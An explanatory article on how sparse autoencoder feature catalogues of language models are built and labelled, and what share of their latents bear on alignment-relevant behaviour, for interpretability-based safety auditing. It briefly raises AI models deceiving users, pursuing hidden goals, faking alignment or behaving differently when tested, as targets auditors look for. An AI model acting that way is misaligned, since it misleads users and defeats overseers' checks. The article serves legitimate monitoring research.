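# What fraction of a language model's internal features matter for alignment-relevant behaviour

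## What features are and why auditors want to know how many matter

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the network's internal computation as well as its output. The field's best-known recent product is the feature catalogue, a list of thousands or millions of patterns in a model's internal activity, each with a short label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

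Safety auditors, who check models for unwanted conduct, would like to use these catalogues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) puts monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition first among the field's goals. But an auditor checking whether a model deceives its users has little use for an entry about commas. The share of entries relevant to such a question, and how an auditor can find them, depend a good deal on what the entries are and how researchers make them.

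### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of layer *l* as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

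$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. Its value at one layer, for one token, is an activation, typically a vector of thousands of numbers. (Researchers also use "activation" for the strength with which a single feature fires.) Researchers study these vectors because everything the model carries forward from the text to its next prediction has to pass through them.

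The obvious unit to study is the neuron, one of the individual numbers inside a feed-forward block, and early work started there. But single neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives each property a direction in the activation space and lets the directions overlap a little. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few properties are present at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and some researchers doubt that neurons are as polysemantic as it implies.

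In this view, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the text or of the model's processing. The problem is to find these directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a catalogue

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen language model. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. The learned units are called latents, and these are what people count when they count features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a set of SAEs that Google released for its open Gemma 3 models, uses the term to distinguish the learned units from the features that a model may or may not contain.

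Let *x* be an activation with *n* numbers, and let the SAE have *M* latents, with *M* much larger than *n* (Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times as the usual range). The SAE computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first equation is the encoding. Each row of the encoder matrix corresponds to one latent, and its product with *x*, plus a bias, measures how strongly the activation matches that latent. The function σ then sets small values to zero. The result is the sparse code *f*, which has one number per latent, nearly all of them zero. The second equation is the reconstruction. Each column of the decoder matrix is a latent's direction, and the SAE adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied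 by its strength. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty of λ for every active latent. The number of active latents is called the L0.

A toy example shows what the penalty on active latents does. A model's activations have two numbers, and its SAE has four latents: bridges (1, 0), San Francisco (0, 1), Golden Gate Bridge (0.6, 0.8) and code errors (−0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, with no biases, and σ sets anything below 4.5 to zero. For the activation (3.2, 3.9), the four products are 3.2, 3.9, 5.04 and −0.22, so only the third latent fires, and the code is (0, 0, 5.04, 0). The decoder returns 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03), which leaves a squared error of about 0.05. With λ = 0.1 and one active latent, the penalty adds 0.1, so the loss is about 0.15.

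The bridge and San Francisco latents together, at strengths 3.2 and 3.9, would have rebuilt the activation exactly. But activating two latents adds a penalty of 0.2, which gives the pair a higher total loss than the single, more specific latent. With λ at zero, the pair would have the lower loss. The entries in a catalogue therefore depend partly on settings that researchers choose, not only on the model.

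The L0 term is hard to train on directly because small changes in the latents don't change the count, so it provides no gradient. Earlier SAEs instead used an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active latents, which also weakens latents that should fire strongly. Newer designs avoid this. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, using an approximate gradient, while "Top-k" SAEs keep the *k* largest values and discard the rest.

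In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used an L1 penalty to train three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They also checked whether the latents just duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the latents they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. After reading 50 random examples of each, they judged the neurons much harder to interpret than the latents.

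Some latents never or almost never fire. These dead latents can make up much of a catalogue. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, roughly 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the "34 million" catalogue has about 12 million working entries. Bad starting values or too strong a sparsity penalty early in training can cause dead latents. Engineers sometimes revive them by resetting them on examples that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

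Whether a latent looks dead also depends on the text used to test it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through an SAE with 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B. About 15% of the latents never fired. That figure fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with 256-token passages of text closer to the SAE's own training data. A latent that looks dead may fire on a kind of text that nobody has tried, which is of some concern if that text is, for example, a model planning to mislead someone.

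### How latents get their labels

Latents have no labels after training, only index numbers. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE is number 31,164,353. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use another language model to do it.

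The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues is typical. They first record which latents fire on which tokens over a large sample of text. For each latent, they then show a language model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and the model writes a short label. A language model is then used to score the label. One test, called detection, gives it the label and a mix of passages and has it pick out the ones on which the latent fires. Another, called fuzzing, has it judge whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. A label that does well at fuzzing and badly at detection probably names the right word but misses the context that makes the latent fire. Writing the labels is inexpensive, at about $200 per million latents.

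Label accuracy is more of a problem. If the labelling model sees only the passages that make a latent fire most strongly, it tends to write a specific label that fits those passages but not the weaker firings. If it sees passages from the whole range, the label can become too broad to mean much. In a related result, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well passages matched the proposed meanings of four hand-picked latents, and found that strong firings matched well but weaker ones matched less closely. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes an agent that tests and revises its own labels, argues that labels written in a single pass often lack any such check and fail to capture latents with several distinct meanings. *SAEExplainer* (2026) similarly argues that current methods are prone to hallucinated explanations. An auditor who searches a catalogue by keyword will miss a relevant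 latent if its label is wrong.

A second difficulty is that a label made from input text describes when a latent fires, which can differ from what the latent does. Better labelling of the same kind would not fix this. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description of the input predicts when it fires. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates input-based labelling from output-based labelling, where researchers compute which words a latent's direction makes more or less likely.

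Researchers have to intervene on a latent to establish that it affects behaviour. Ablation means switching a latent off while the model runs, usually by setting its strength to zero or to an average value, and seeing what changes in the output. Steering means raising a latent's strength, or sometimes pushing it far below zero, to move the output towards or away from what the latent stands for. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum natural strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they raised the strength of a latent for code errors on a program with no bug, the model produced an error message.

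### Surface, topic and behaviour features

Alignment-relevant behaviour is conduct that bears on whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. It covers refusal (declining a request), deception (leading someone to believe something false), hidden goals (pursuing an aim while concealing it), sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) and awareness of being tested (a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it). Latents can differ considerably in how directly they relate to this behaviour.

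A surface feature fires on particular tokens, spelling, punctuation or grammar. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes one in a Gemma 2 model that fires on various spellings of the word "primary". Moderate steering with this feature had no meaningful effect. Strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary".

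A topic feature fires when the text is about some subject. One example is a Claude 3 Sonnet latent that responds to discussions of neuroscience books and courses, psychology, and related philosophy. It tracks meaning rather than spelling, but its firing pattern alone gives no reason to expect that it controls how the model treats people.

A behaviour feature is one that, when changed, alters what the model does. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal features in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They took a request for help with hacking, followed it with a refusal, and noted which latents fired often and strongly on the refusal's tokens. Steering with selected latents then pushed the models towards refusing other requests, including harmless ones.

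An auditor can most easily go wrong by confusing a latent's topic with the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues, who report latents for deception and power-seeking among many others, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A latent labelled "deception" might fire on a spy novel and have no effect on whether the model itself is honest. A latent can also involve both topic and behaviour, as the code-error latent does when it fires on a subject and, under steering, changes what the model writes. But changing the output is not enough to make a latent relevant to alignment. Arad and colleagues steered with a latent for hair and got fluent sentences about hair, an effect that doesn't matter to a safety auditor.

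### The auditor's problem

An auditor with a question about deception thus has a catalogue with far more entries than anyone can read. Its labels can be wrong, and finding a feature labelled "deception" does not settle the auditor's question. At one minute per entry and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need almost nine years to read the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet catalogue and about 280 to read the largest. Catalogues for open models are no easier to read through. Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for three places in every layer of each Gemma 3 model it covers, and each SAE has between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. Templeton and colleagues describe exploring millions of features as an important open problem.

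How hard it is to audit a catalogue of latents depends on the share that matter. In a catalogue of a million, if one latent in a hundred bears on alignment-relevant behaviour, 10,000 are relevant. A random sample of 500 should contain about five of them, so an auditor could learn something just by sampling. If the share is one in 100,000, only ten are relevant, and a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none. A screening method that wrongly passes only 1% of the irrelevant latents would then return roughly 10,000 false leads along with, at most, the ten relevant latents. Finding no sign of deception in 200 promising latents is also much more reassuring if the catalogue holds thousands of relevant latents than if it holds ten.

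## How the fraction is defined and counted

The share of a feature catalogue that matters depends on what one counts, which features qualify as relevant, and how strong the evidence for each one has to be. Different choices can change that share several hundredfold for the same SAE.

A hypothetical SAE has 1,000 latents, 400 of them dead. Twelve latents fire on text about deception, and steering with two of those also changes how honest the model is. The twelve make up 1.2% of all latents and 2% of live ones, while the two that affect honesty make up 0.2% of all latents. If 50 latents are active on a typical token and each of the twelve fires on one token in 10,000, the twelve produce only about 0.002% of all firings. On a prompt where the model lies, though, the two latents that affect honesty might contribute a good deal to the output.

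The share of latents matters most to an auditor who has to read their labels, since a rare latent's label takes as long to read as a common one's. The share of firings describes what the model's activity usually consists of.

### Safety features in a small chat model

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted safety features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained SAEs at layer 17, near the middle of the model, where they expected abstract concepts to be easiest to interpret. Five reconstruct the output of the feed-forward block and one reconstructs the residual stream. Each has 20,480 latents, ten times the 2,048 numbers in an activation. All use the Top-k design, and they differ mainly in *k*, the number of latents that stay active on each token.

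Weng and colleagues count a feature as relevant if it responds to pornography, politics, violence or terrorism. To test for this, they built 10,000 contrastive pairs by having a language model rewrite queries that contained one of these concepts, removing the concept and keeping the rest of the wording as close as possible. In one pair, the original reports that police shot a man dead after he stabbed two workers at a foot spa. In the rewrite, the man gets into a physical altercation and ends up injured. Another original describes a game called "Terror Attack" in which terrorist organisations have seized a military camp. The rewrite replaces the organisations with "enemy forces" but keeps the title, so a latent for the word "terror" would fire on both versions, while one for terrorist groups might fire only on the original.

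For each latent *j* and *n* pairs, they computed a delta frequency:

$$\text{freq}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1 - Q_{D,i})$$

*Q*<sub>C,i</sub> is 1 if the latent fires on the original query of pair *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *Q*<sub>D,i</sub> is the same for the rewrite. Each product is 1 only when the latent fires on the original but not on the rewrite, so the delta frequency is the share of pairs where this happens. Weng and colleagues then counted the latents with a delta frequency above 0.25, a threshold they picked because it separated their SAEs well. It is also a sensible floor, because a latent that fired at random on a fraction *p* of all queries would have an expected delta frequency of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25.

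This count is quick to compute, and they used it to predict which SAE would yield the most safety features. To select the features themselves, they used a different test:

$$\text{precision}_j = \frac{\sum_i Q_{C,i}}{\sum_i Q_{C,i} + \sum_i Q_{D,i}}, \qquad \text{recall}_j = \frac{\sum_i Q_{C,i}}{n}$$

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur on originals, and recall is the share of originals on which it fires. In a benchmark with more than 70 categories of risk, a latent passed if its precision was above 0.75 and its recall was above 0.2. The recall threshold is low because one latent usually covers only part of a concept.

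Suppose there are 100 pairs about insults. A latent for one family of swear words fires on 22 originals and on the rewrites of two of them. Its recall is 0.22 and its precision is 22/24, or 0.92, so it passes the filter, although its delta frequency is only 0.20. A latent for commas fires on 90 originals and on the rewrites of 85 of them. Its recall is 0.90, but its precision is 0.51 and its delta frequency is 0.05, so it fails both tests.

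A language model then wrote a label for each latent that passed. The counts for layer 17 are below, with shares calculated from the 20,480 latents in each SAE.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Latents with delta frequency above 0.25 | Safety-domain features | Share of all latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward, *k* = 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 1.8% |
| Feed-forward, *k* = 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 5.7% |
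| Feed-forward, *k* = 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 3.8% |
| Feed-forward, *k* = 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 1.3% |
| Feed-forward, *k* = 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Residual stream, *k* = 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 | 2.5% |

The share ranges from zero to 5.7%, even though every row uses the same model, layer and definition of relevance. The SAE with the most accurate reconstruction has no safety features. The share also depends on the test used. At *k* = 200 on the feed-forward output, it is 2.0% with the delta-frequency threshold and 5.7% with the precision and recall filter.

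Excluding dead latents makes little difference here. About 98% of the latents in the *k* = 200 feed-forward SAE fired at least once on the text used for labelling, so counting only live latents gives a share of 5.8%. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet catalogue, 65% of latents were dead, so excluding them would almost triple any share.

The count peaks at *k* = 200. Weng and colleagues suggest this is because safety topics occupy a small region of the model's activation space, and as more latents become active at once, the SAE spreads its latents more evenly and assigns fewer to that region. They reproduced the pattern in a small simulation, but the filter may also contribute to it. At *k* = 2,000, the average latent fires on almost 10% of tokens. If a latent counts as firing on a query when it fires on any token in it, and if firings were independent, the average latent would fire on over 99%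 of 50-token queries, originals and rewrites alike, so its precision would be near 0.5. At *k* = 20, it would fire on about 5% of queries, well short of the recall threshold. These figures are rough because real firings cluster by subject, but the same thresholds may be much harder to pass at some settings than at others.

### What the 5.7% measures

The 5.7% figure is probably too high for a general-purpose SAE, because Weng and colleagues trained their SAEs on queries and responses about the same four subjects. An SAE trained on a lot of text about violence is likely to use more of its latents on violence.

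The filter also selects latents by topic. A latent that fires on text about terrorism passes, whatever the model then does with that text. None of the four subjects is deception, refusal or a hidden goal, and Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) as a subject for later work. They describe their evidence as mainly correlational. In preliminary experiments, steering a few latents changed the model's behaviour in the direction the labels suggested, but they did not test the whole set.

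Several of the features labelled as adult content respond to web addresses rather than to a subject in the ordinary sense. When Weng and colleagues asked the model what 20 adult websites were for, one latent tracked the meaning of the address and two others tracked its form. All three barely fired on OnlyFans, although the model classified the site as adult with high confidence. The model could therefore identify the site with little activity from the latents that seemed responsible.

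Two of the measurements need some care as well. The labels for the 1,160 features are only modestly accurate: when a language model used them to predict where each latent would fire, the average correlation with the real firings was 0.29. And the precision figures assume that half of all queries contain the concept. Consider a latent that fires on 30% of violent queries and 9% of the rest. Its precision on the pairs is 0.77, enough to pass. If only 1% of passages were violent, about 3% of its firings would be on violent passages. (The real figure would probably be better, since the rewrites are deliberately close to the originals and most ordinary text is not.)

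### How the size of the catalogue changes the share

Even with a fixed definition of relevance, the denominator depends on how many latents the researchers chose to train. This choice matters more because wider SAEs split and combine features found in narrower ones, rather than only adding more features of the same kinds in the same proportions.

In feature splitting, the best-known case, a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary characters.

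They also explain how a larger SAE can combine features, using the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to rebuild a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and rebuild the square with only one. The penalty on active latents favours the combined latents, as it favoured the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the toy example, though they add no new information. If an auditor measures the share of latents that involve blue, it doubles from one in six for the small SAE to three in nine for the larger one, even though the model is the same.

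To find out how much of a larger SAE is new, Leask and colleagues developed a method they call stitching. They add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and check the reconstruction. If it improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent mostly duplicates something already there. Since testing every combination would take too long, they used a shortcut: a latent counts as new if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

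By this test, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, were new compared with a 768-latent SAE for the same model. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. The other 879 represented information that the smaller SAE had represented with at most 768. A larger SAE can therefore have more relevant latents because it finds missing features or because it splits features the smaller one already had. Counting the relevant latents doesn't distinguish new features from split ones.

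Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a first one, to see whether latents could be broken down further. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. The second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns are incomplete, but they make it harder to say what one feature is. If a latent for "an AI system lying to its user" split into AI systems, lying and customer service, it would be unclear whether an auditor should count one relevant feature, one-third of one, or two. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

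### Different SAEs for the same model disagree

SAE training starts from random numbers, so SAEs trained with different random seeds can learn different features. To measure the difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

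Between SAEs trained with different seeds on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 latents were shared, compared with 42% of about 32,000 for the smaller Pythia 160M. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap fell as the SAEs got wider and as more latents were active at once, though it was higher for older designs with an L1 penalty. Many of the unmatched latents had good labels, so an auditor can't dismiss them all as noise.

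The measured disagreement between SAEs also depends on how similar two latents must be to count as shared. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared just 2% of its latents with the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, but 67% if the two pairings only had to agree on a partner, regardless of similarity. With 50 million tokens, the figure under their criterion rose to 29%, while reconstruction quality hardly changed. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that another team would find the same features.

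*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that differences between training runs have a limited effect on the count. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. In their main setting, 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones on average, and removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Taken together, the unstable latents also spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, though the SAEs divided it differently.

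This is reassuring about the model's everyday activity, but less so about rare behaviour. A latent that fires only when a model hides something would contribute very little to average prediction on web text, so low average impact can't show that it is unimportant.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, challenge the view that catalogues are arbitrary. They propose that models contain a definite set of basic features, and that wider SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Some broad features disappeared as the SAE grew and came back when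 it grew further. This stopped happening when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so splitting may result partly from too strict a limit on active latents.

These results have not settled the matter for chat models, whose activations differ from token to token. Even if the theory is right, the share would still change with the size of the catalogue. The 70% of latents that persist number about 2,900, or just over 2% of the largest catalogue. The rest of that catalogue is largely rarer features, and nobody knows in advance whether the same proportion of them are alignment-relevant. The theory would let researchers say which features a catalogue of a given size should already contain.

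### Weighting latents by how often they fire

All the shares so far give every latent equal weight. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in 2025 research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that this can mislead. They were concerned with the usual way of scoring an SAE, which averages label quality over all its latents.

They imagine a deliberately bad SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on activations of 4,000 numbers each. About 127,000 of the latents each fire on one particular pair of adjacent words, so they are easy to label. The other 4,000 reconstruct the rest of the activation, fire constantly and can't be interpreted. A simple average over latents rates this SAE 97% interpretable, even though nearly all the latents active on a typical token are uninterpretable.

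Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent fires. The same can be done for relevance. Let *r<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if latent *j* is relevant and 0 if not, and let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the fraction of tokens on which it fires. With *M* latents, the two shares are

$$\text{share of latents} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad \text{share of firings} = \frac{\sum_{j} p_j\, r_j}{\sum_{j} p_j}$$

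The sum in the denominator of the second fraction is the average number of active latents per token, or L0. The share of firings is the probability that a random active latent on a random token is relevant.

The choice of average affected the results when Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs on Gemma 2 9B. The simple averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted ones showed that labels generally got worse as more latents were active per token. A breakdown by frequency showed that the most frequently active latents tended to be the hardest to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest reporting both averages, and acknowledge that frequent latents may represent something real that researchers don't yet understand.

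Weighting by frequency has a drawback for auditors, because a rare latent for misleading people would have almost no weight on ordinary web text and much more on transcripts of models misleading people. A share of firings therefore means little without a description of the text it was measured on. Another option is to weight latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a chosen output.

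### Errors in the count when relevant features are rare

The labeller, usually a language model, also makes mistakes, and when relevant latents are rare, even a low error rate can swamp the count.

Suppose that 0.5% of 20,480 latents, or about 102, are relevant. A labeller that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 20,378 will flag about 92 relevant latents and 408 irrelevant ones. About 18% of the 500 flagged latents are therefore relevant.

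If 5.7% of latents were relevant, as in the *k* = 200 feed-forward SAE, about 73% of the latents flagged by the same labeller would be relevant, compared with about 2% if the share were 0.05%.

The false alarms distort the estimate of the share as well. Someone who simply reported the flagged latents in the first example would give a share of 2.4%, almost five times the true figure. It is possible to correct for this if the error rates are known:

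$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5%, the correct share. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the labeller's false-positive rate. If that rate were 2.4% instead of 2%, the same 500 flagged latents would imply a share of about 0.05%, ten times lower. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to check a random sample of several thousand irrelevant latents with a more reliable method than the labeller.

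## How much of a catalogue tracks tokens, spelling and grammar

False alarms in a count come from irrelevant latents, which make up most of any catalogue. If these mostly track commas, word endings and single words, an auditor could filter out many of them with little effort. Estimates of how many latents do this range from about 0.1% to almost 70%, largely because researchers distinguish surface form from meaning in different ways.

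### Why common tokens take up latents

The most direct case that catalogues are mostly surface bookkeeping comes from Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*. They studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019. By their estimate, between 35% and 45% of the latents rebuild common single tokens, and almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens. (The figures overlap because one latent can do both.)

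Their explanation starts with how unevenly short sequences of tokens occur in the training text. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, many are over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence. The layout of the training passages adds to the imbalance, because each passage begins with a special start marker and an activation depends only on the tokens up to its position. The first token after the marker can therefore produce only about 50,000 activations, one for each entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the common ones recur very often.

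Squared-error training weights every activation equally, so a sequence matters in proportion to how often it occurs. If sequence *c* occurs *n<sub>c</sub>* times and the SAE rebuilds it with an average squared error of *e<sub>c</sub>*, the total error is

$$\sum_c n_c\, e_c$$

Suppose a latent for the word "the" would reduce the error by 1 on each of a million occurrences, while a latent for threats phrased as compliments would reduce it by 50 on each of 100 occurrences. The first would reduce the total error by 1,000,000 and the second by 5,000, so training will favour the first, although an auditor would much rather have the second.

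This matters more because the surrounding text often doesn't change an activation beyond recognition. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut the input to its last three tokens, the activations in GPT-2 small generally stayed close to the originals, even in later layers. As the explanation predicts, the more common a token was, the more accurately the SAEs rebuilt it and the fewer latents they used.

Researchers tested which latents respond to single tokens by running each token through the model on its own, after the start marker. At layer 8 of 12, 76% of the latents fired on at least one token. For 39% of these, the token with the strongest response in this test correctly predicted what the latent would fire on, and for 66% at least one of the predicted tokens was right. A minority of latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these had more interesting meanings.

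They also read the first 21 latents in the layer 8 catalogue. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With". Another five responded to a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", though one of these also depended on context. One latent fired on whatever token came after "sorry" or "apologize". An auditor could easily mistake it for a feature about remorse.

### Moving tokens into a lookup table

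To free latents for other uses, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token. The encoder works as before, but the reconstruction gains a term that depends only on the current token *t*:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Each token's vector in the table starts as the activation that the token produces on its own, and training then adjusts it. For the word "bank" in a passage about rivers, the table supplies the part of the activation that "bank" contributes in any text, and the latents only have to add the changes due to this passage.

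These tokenized SAEs needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary ones for the same accuracy, and they reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token. The table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model. When reconstructions replaced the activations at one of three layers, the model's predictions worsened 22% to 41% less with a tokenized SAE than with an ordinary one, although both SAEs had little training.

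The token information moves into the table, which has about 50,000 entries, compared with 12,288 latents in the GPT-2 SAEs. But an auditor doesn't have to read those entries, because each one's label is its token.

Removing single-token features still leaves many other surface features. Among the first 25 latents of one tokenized SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm found only one that tracked a text's overall theme (film plots). Most of the others responded to parts of words, pairs of tokens or patterns around punctuation. In a blind comparison, they scored 20 latents from each of several SAEs from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 when they added the table to a Top-k SAE. They call this result preliminary because the sample is small. Percentages from GPT-2 small also may not carry over to current models.

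### A much stricter count

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for single-token features among 3.9 million latents from six models and found very few. They examined the 20 tokens on which each latent fired most strongly. A latent qualified if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest and at least 60% of the 20 tokens were the same complete word.

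The count for GPT-2 small depends heavily on these settings. The shares below are of all 294,912 latents in its 12 layers.

| Minimum gap between the two strongest activations | Minimum share of the same word | Complete words only | Latents | Share of all latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | No | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 60% | No | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 60% | Yes | 364 | 0.12% |
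| 40% | 70% | Yes | 148 | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues report the 364 latents as 1.48%, because they divide the count from all layers by the number of latents in a single layer. About 91% of the 364 are in the first layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the same definition gives only about 23 latents across all 42 layers.

Requiring complete words removes over 90% of the matches, so most of the latents that looked like single-token detectors responded to word fragments or other tokens without a space in front. Requiring one dominant word also excludes latents for sets of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and for pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm count all of these as surface features. Both estimates can therefore be right, because few latents detect exactly one whole word but many respond mainly to the last token or two.

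### Word families, concepts and context

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used broader categories. They trained an unusual SAE on Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model from Meta. For each token, the SAE takes the activation from whichever of nine layers most influences the next prediction. Human annotators and GPT-4o then sorted 100 of its latents by what triggers them. For each of GPT-4o's categories, the last three columns show which layers the activations came from.

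| Trigger | Example | Humans | GPT-4o | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word or word family | "act", "acting", "acted" | 31% | 33% | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A concept across different words | "impose", "enforce" | 42% | 38% | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| A role in context | comparisons with "than" or "compared" | 8% | 6% | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
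| Punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise | "Mr", "Ms", "Dr" | 19% | 23% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

The word-family and token-level groups together make up 50% of the sample by the human count and 56% by GPT-4o's. But Zeng and colleagues sampled only from latents that fired strongly in at least four contexts, which about 5,300 of the SAE's 16,384 latents did. These percentages therefore describe only the most readable third of the catalogue, and the other two-thirds could have a very different mix.

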